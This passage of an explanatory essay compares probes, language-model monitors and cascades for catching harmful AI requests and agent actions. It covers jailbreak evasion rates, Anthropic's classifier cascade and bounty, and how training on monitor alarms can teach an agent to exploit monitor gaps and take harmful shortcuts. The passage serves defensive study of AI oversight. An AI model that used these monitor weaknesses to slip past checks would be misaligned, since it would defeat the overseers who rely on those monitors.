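Probes and language models don't use the same columns, so researchers have to measure their resistance to evasion directly. Kramár and colleagues included two sets of disguised cyberattack requests in their tests of monitors for Gemini. One set used public jailbreaks, and the other came from an automated red team, a program that looks for requests that get past safeguards. None of the monitors had been trained on either set.

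| Monitor | Missed, undisguised short attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, red-team prompts | Flagged, harmless short security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Attention probe (selected) | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 25.5% |
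| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% |

The mean linear probe missed 70% of known jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for the selected attention probe and 8.7% for Flash. The moving-average probe uses a weighted sum trained in the same way but missed only 3.0%, so linearity doesn't explain the failure. It raised few extra false alarms on short prompts. Both linear probes flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts, though the moving-average probe flagged somewhat more of the harmless security questions. The activations therefore contained a signal that a linear probe could use, but averaging over the whole prompt lost it.

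The moving average is still a poor choice overall, because it raises so many false alarms on long prompts and multi-turn conversations. A company might use it for short prompts only. Nobody has tested whether a linear probe can keep this resistance to jailbreaks without raising so many false alarms.

The attention probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than undisguised attacks, perhaps because the jailbreaks look unusual. Its advantage over the mean linear probe almost disappeared on the red-team prompts, where it missed 42% and the linear probe missed 48%. Flash missed 21%. A language model that reads the text seems better at recognising a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, although Flash Lite did no better than the attention probe. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, and that doing so may be impossible.

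In 2024, the evidence seemed to favour probes, because *Activation Monitoring* found that simple probes withstood adversarial attacks better than text classifiers, however much access the attacker had. But most of its text classifiers were specialised safety models of that time, and general-purpose models such as Flash are probably much harder to fool. The Gemini figures don't reverse the result for every probe, since the attention probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than any of the three language models. The older finding supports using activations as evidence, but it no longer supports a general claim that probes are harder to evade.

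Neural monitors also look far worse under optimised attacks. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor OpenAI had used in production went from missing 0.5% of attacks to missing 20.8% with more optimisation. The red-team figures for Gemini likewise reflect one level of attack effort, and a stronger adversary might change the monitors' ranking as well as the figures.

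### Keeping the rule secret

If its rule stayed secret, the monitor in the threshold example would keep its 84% detection rate with the threshold at 2, because nobody could adapt to the rule. But Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the verdicts. If that happens, detection falls to 50%, and the company may not notice, because missed emails don't raise alarms.

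Secrecy gives a short rule list little protection because an adversary has relatively few possibilities to search. There are about nine billion lists of five rules drawn from 100 candidate conditions, roughly as many as there are passwords of seven lower-case letters, which are considered weak. A neural monitor has vastly more possible settings, but an adversary doesn't need to know them all to evade it. Griffin and colleagues developed their attacks without using the monitor they were testing, so its secrecy didn't prevent the misses.

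Secrecy can also make a monitor less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that designs its classifier for people who will respond to it, but then hides the classifier. People still try to respond, using what they can learn from others. The *price of opacity* is

(error when people have to guess the rule) − (error when people know the rule).

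Suppose the email monitor's threshold is lowered to 1, but the senders, who all want to pass, believe it is 1.1. Someone whose harmless email scores 1.8 edits it until it scores just under 1.1, and someone whose harmless email scores 1.05 leaves it alone. The monitor flags both. Every harmless email that originally scored between 1 and 2 is now flagged, so the false positive rate is 16% instead of 2.3%. Only 2.3% of harmless emails originally scored between 1 and 1.1, where the real and believed thresholds give different results, but the mistake affects 13.6% of them. Ghalme and colleagues prove that small errors can grow in this way, because people who adapt end up crowded near the threshold.

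The same mistake also gets harmful senders caught, raising detection from 84% to 98%. In a million emails, secrecy catches 14 more harmful ones but raises about 136,000 more false alarms, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how the company weighs the two. Ghalme and colleagues point out that the price of opacity can also be negative, but in their experiments with loan applications it could be large. Secrecy did most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had fewer people to learn from.

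Publishing a rule for monitoring an office assistant is most useful if honest staff can act on it. For example, staff who know that the monitor flags mass emails to outsiders can send the newsletter through an approved mailing tool. If they can't act on the rule, publishing it helps only the adversary. A company can also show the rule to auditors and affected staff while keeping it from the agent. This requires some care about where the rule is stored, because an agent with access to the shared drive can read anything there.

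Another option is to change the rule now and then. Hsu and colleagues propose using the Rashomon set, the many models that score nearly as well as the best one, as a stock of replacements. When someone finds a way past the current monitor, the company switches to another model from the set without retraining. This works only if the replacement disagrees with the old monitor on the affected cases. For linear rules, a change of length η aimed at weights **ŵ** lowers the score under other weights **w** by

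η‖**w**‖cos(**w**, **ŵ**),

where the cosine is 1 for weights that point the same way and 0 for weights at right angles. If **ŵ** = (3, 4) and η = 0.2, the score under the old rule falls by 1. Under **w** = (5, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the score falls by only 0.6. In the threshold example, a replacement like this would detect 66% of the altered emails, compared with 50% for the old monitor. In tests on small decision trees, Hsu and colleagues likewise found that the trees least like the best one tended to do best on inputs altered to fool it.

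Adversaries can adapt again, and a company that publishes many different candidate trees reveals more about the log they came from than it would with one small tree. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, an outsider could reconstruct the training data more accurately when the published trees were more varied. If the log contains confidential emails, the company should publish at most the tree it uses.

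### When training does the evading

Keeping the monitor's rule secret gives little protection if its alarms are used to train the agent, because training needs only the verdicts, not the rule. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task properly and 1.2 for a harmful shortcut that makes the result look better, and each alarm reduces its reward by 2. If the monitor detects a share d of the shortcuts, the average reward for a shortcut is 1.2 − 2d. At 84% detection that is −0.48, so training discourages the shortcut. But if some version of the shortcut raises an alarm only 5% of the time, its average reward is 1.1, which is more than the reward for honest work. The monitor would have to catch every version at least 10% of the time to remove the incentive.

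Researchers can train models to defeat probes, so monitoring activations instead of text doesn't remove this danger. With a readable monitor, the company can at least see which gaps an agent might learn to exploit. The three-leaf tree for emails misses salaries pasted into the body of a message, so an agent trained against that tree may start pasting them there. The company can check for this before it deploys the agent. It can't plan such checks for a neural monitor, because nobody knows that monitor's gaps in advance. With either kind, it is safer to leave the alarms out of the reward and to test the trained agent with a second monitor that wasn't used in its training.

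## What is gained by putting a simple monitor in front of a neural one?

A company can combine a simple monitor and a neural one in a cascade. The simple monitor checks every case and passes only the doubtful ones to the neural monitor, usually a language model, which takes more compute to run. The company can tolerate far more false alarms from the simple monitor than it could if that monitor worked alone, because most of the alarms only lead to a closer look.

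### Two thresholds and a cost formula

The cheap monitor gives each email a score, and the company sets a lower and an upper threshold. An email at or below the lower threshold goes out. An email at or above the upper threshold raises an alarm. Anything in between goes to the costlier monitor, which decides. The average cost per email is

c₁ + αc₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap monitor, c₂ the cost of the other one and α the share of emails that the cheap monitor escalates. If the costlier monitor costs 1 per email, the cheap one costs 0.01 and 5.5% of emails are escalated, the average is 0.01 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.065. That is about a fifteenth of the cost of running the costlier monitor on everything.

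*StepShield* (2026) calculates the saving for a cascade with a readable first stage. Fixed text patterns check each step an agent takes, and a language model judges the steps the patterns don't settle. The patterns settled 74.2% of steps, though not necessarily correctly. The language model costs $0.0003 per step and the patterns almost nothing, so the average cost per step falls to about $0.00008. The saving hardly changed with the share of rogue runs, because the number of steps sent to the language model depended mostly on how complicated the harmless steps looked.

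Kramár and colleagues choose the thresholds by first sending every case to the language model. They then reassign cases to the probe, working inward from both ends of its scale and always choosing the end that adds the least error for each call saved. A company could also meet an exact budget by switching at random between two pairs of thresholds, but an attacker could then resend the same request until the more lenient pair was used.

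Escalating the cases with middling scores assumes that these are the ones the simple monitor is likely to get wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) points out that a probe can also give extreme scores to cases it gets wrong, and that escalating a case is pointless if the second monitor would repeat the mistake. It proposes a different signal for deciding what to escalate, with a guarantee on either the share of cases escalated or the safety performance.

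### Harm that never reaches the second monitor

Suppose 100 of a million emails are harmful, and the simple monitor clears five of them and escalates the other 95 to the language model. If the language model catches 90% of the harmful emails it receives, the cascade catches 85 or 86. Even a perfect language model would catch only 95, because the five cleared emails never reach it. An attacker who can keep an email's score below the simple monitor's lower threshold doesn't have to fool the language model.

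The cascade loses fewer detections when the two monitors miss the same emails. If the five that the simple monitor clears are among the ten that the language model would have missed anyway, the cascade still catches 90. Independent errors therefore reduce detection in a cascade that can only clear or escalate, but they also reduce false alarms, because both monitors have to flag the same harmless email. If the simple monitor flags 5.5% of harmless emails and the language model flags 0.1%, independent errors would leave about 55 false alarms in the million, compared with 1,000 from the language model alone.

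A cascade of this kind cannot catch more harm than the neural monitor would alone. To catch more, it must let the simple monitor influence the alarms, either through an upper threshold that triggers an alarm directly or by adding its score to the neural monitor's.

### How Anthropic's cascade works

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that stops Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier system used separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's reply. The team replaced them with an exchange classifier, a language model that evaluates the reply in the context of the request. The exchange classifier was harder to get past but needed 50% more computation.

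To reduce the cost, the team first put a language model about a third of the size in front of the larger one, and it escalated roughly 10% of traffic. The formula gives a cost of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, of which the smaller model accounts for 77%, the same share the team reports. Because the smaller model now accounted for most of the cost, the team replaced it with a linear probe.

The probe uses activations from every layer of the guarded model and produces a score at each token. The team made two changes to its training. The first was to average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one token with a freak score can't raise an alarm. (In use, a moving average does the same job and needs only one stored number.)

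The second change concerns the labels, which apply to a whole exchange even though the probe has to judge it while the model is still writing. A harmful exchange may open harmlessly, and ordinary training would push up the scores of that opening too. The team therefore multiplied the usual penalty at each token t by a weight

wₜ = e^(zₜ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)),

where zₜ is the smoothed score. Suppose an exchange has smoothed scores of −3, −3, −3 and 2. The last token gets 98% of the weight, instead of 25% under equal weighting. If the exchange is harmful, training mostly ignores the harmless opening. If it is harmless, training concentrates on bringing down the one high score, which would have been a false alarm.

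The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. It did better than the smaller language model and almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The team cut off exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so the test left out the very long prompts that defeated some probes on Gemini.

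Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two language-model classifiers. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores were less correlated than those of the two language models, so their mistakes overlapped less. The team chose the weights for each average using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

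In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them. For those, the verdict depends on

0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score).

If the probe gives a score of 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2. The probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't refuse one.

| System | Compute (earlier system = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries |
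|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, rebuilt by the team | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system costs about one-fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. Making the large classifier more efficient cuts the cost threefold, and the cascade and the probe together cut it roughly another fourteenfold. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

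The improvement in refusals is less clear. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. The published figure for the earlier system was 0.38%, but the version that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt refused only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement did not come from the cascade. The cascade of two language models refused fewer queries than the final system.

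### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

Anthropic offered up to $35,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of questions. Participants had eight target questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

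Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found an attack that met the standard on all eight questions.

This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but one vulnerability is too few to rank them. At the rate for the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the earlier system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between rounds. The results are consistent with the system that uses less compute being about as strong as those that use more, but they don't show that it is stronger.

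A bounty programme doesn't test the full extent of what attackers can do. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, though it took a lot of effort and automated tools. The team also found that faults in the surrounding software could let attacks through, however good the classifiers were.

### What later deployments reported

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, which summarises the model's safety documentation, describes the same two stages for its cybersecurity safeguards: a check of the model's activations, then a classifier that makes the final decision. Blocked requests go to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that safeguards of any kind triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%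 of queries in the earlier trial, because a session can contain many queries and the new safeguards covered more subjects.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the high rate was deliberate. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attack that got past them would be more likely to reach something harmless too. Within days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model until 1 July. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it trained a new classifier anyway. The new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms on routine coding. At that point nobody had reported a universal jailbreak.

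Anthropic began by blocking almost every biology query. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

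The biology update also shows how a company changes a classifier whose rules it can't read. Anthropic describes what the classifier should block in a document it calls a constitution, which it uses to generate training examples. For the update, staff rewrote the constitution, generated new examples, retrained the classifier and tested what it flagged. Anyone at the company can read the constitution, but the classifier only approximates it, whereas an edit to a decision tree takes effect exactly as written.

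### The cascade on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using both thresholds. At its best setting, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. It can do this because the probe decides the cases with extreme scores by itself and is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. Sending Flash more prompts than at this setting raised the error. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

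The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. The error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, and the researchers picked the best setting using results on the test data, which slightly favours the cascade. The paper also gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If every prompt cost the same, then by the cost formula a fiftieth of the cost would allow at most 2% of prompts to go to Flash. The figures could still be consistent if the escalated prompts were shorter than average, since some of the others ran to 900,000 tokens.

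Neither stage of this cascade is readable, because the attention probe is a small neural network. Alfano and colleagues used a stronger, recurrent probe that could do more of the monitoring itself. When they replayed a set of attacks on their model, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor slowed the model's output by only 0.6%. A designer who cares only about computing resources and accuracy has little reason to keep the stage that uses less computing simple.

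### How many decisions stay readable

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep as many decisions as possible readable. Each leaf of a defer tree either decides a case or passes it to another small tree, and the last tree passes the cases it defers to a black box. In one model of bicycle rentals, cases go through up to two trees, with 13 leaves in total, before any reach XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the predictions of many trees.

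The training program adds a penalty η for every case that reaches the black box. Suppose a leaf receives 100 emails, of which 20 are harmful. Letting them all through makes 20 errors. If the black box would get eight of the 100 wrong, the total for deferring is 8 + 100η. With η at 0.05 the total is 13, which is less than 20, so the leaf defers. With η at 0.15 it is 23, so the leaf lets the emails through, which makes 12 more errors than deferring but keeps the decision readable.

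In tests on ordinary tables, the researchers allowed the trees to send at most a quarter of cases to XGBoost:

| Dataset | Single sparse tree | Defer trees with XGBoost | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Android malware | 96.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| FICO loans | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Rl | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

On the first three datasets, the combination recovered nearly all the accuracy a single tree had lost, while small trees decided at least three quarters of the cases. Rl had the largest remaining gap of the datasets whose accuracy the paper tabulates. To come within 2% of XGBoost on all 25 datasets in the study, the trees had to defer about 40% of cases, which left about 60% of decisions readable.

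People would most want explanations for the decisions that the tree defers to the black box. Heile and colleagues found that the black box's error rate on these cases could be more than ten times the tree's error rate on the cases it kept. A reader can at least see from the tree where the difficult cases are, but not how the black box decides them.

These datasets also contain many examples of each class. When harm is rare, the share of readable decisions is a poor measure of how many alarms people can interpret. A tree could clear 99% of emails and send every harmful one to a neural network, leaving no alarm with a readable reason. Similarly, the probe in Anthropic's cascade settles 94.5% of exchanges alone, but a neural classifier is involved in every refusal.

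### What a readable first stage still guarantees

Like a simple monitor, a cascade takes little compute. It can also benefit from the fact that the simple monitor's errors are independent of the neural one's, if the simple monitor's score counts towards the final verdict. It can't be fully audited once a neural network decides any of the cases, because nobody can then list every email that will get through.

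If the first stage is a small tree over plain facts instead of a probe, part of the system can still be audited. Suppose the tree clears internal emails without a restricted attachment and sends everything else to a language model. A reader can see which harms the language model will miss because it never receives the email, such as salaries pasted into a message to the wrong colleague. Checking the tree leaf by leaf also proves that every email carrying a restricted attachment outside the company reaches the language model, though not that the model will stop it.

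For that guarantee, the readable rule must itself block the email, and the language model must not be able to overrule it. The company could forbid the agent from sending payroll files to outsiders and leave the language model to judge the other escalated emails. Like a shield, the ban would hold however badly the language model performed, as long as the rule had correct inputs. But it would also stop the agent from sending the payroll to the company's outside accountants, which the language model might have recognised as legitimate.
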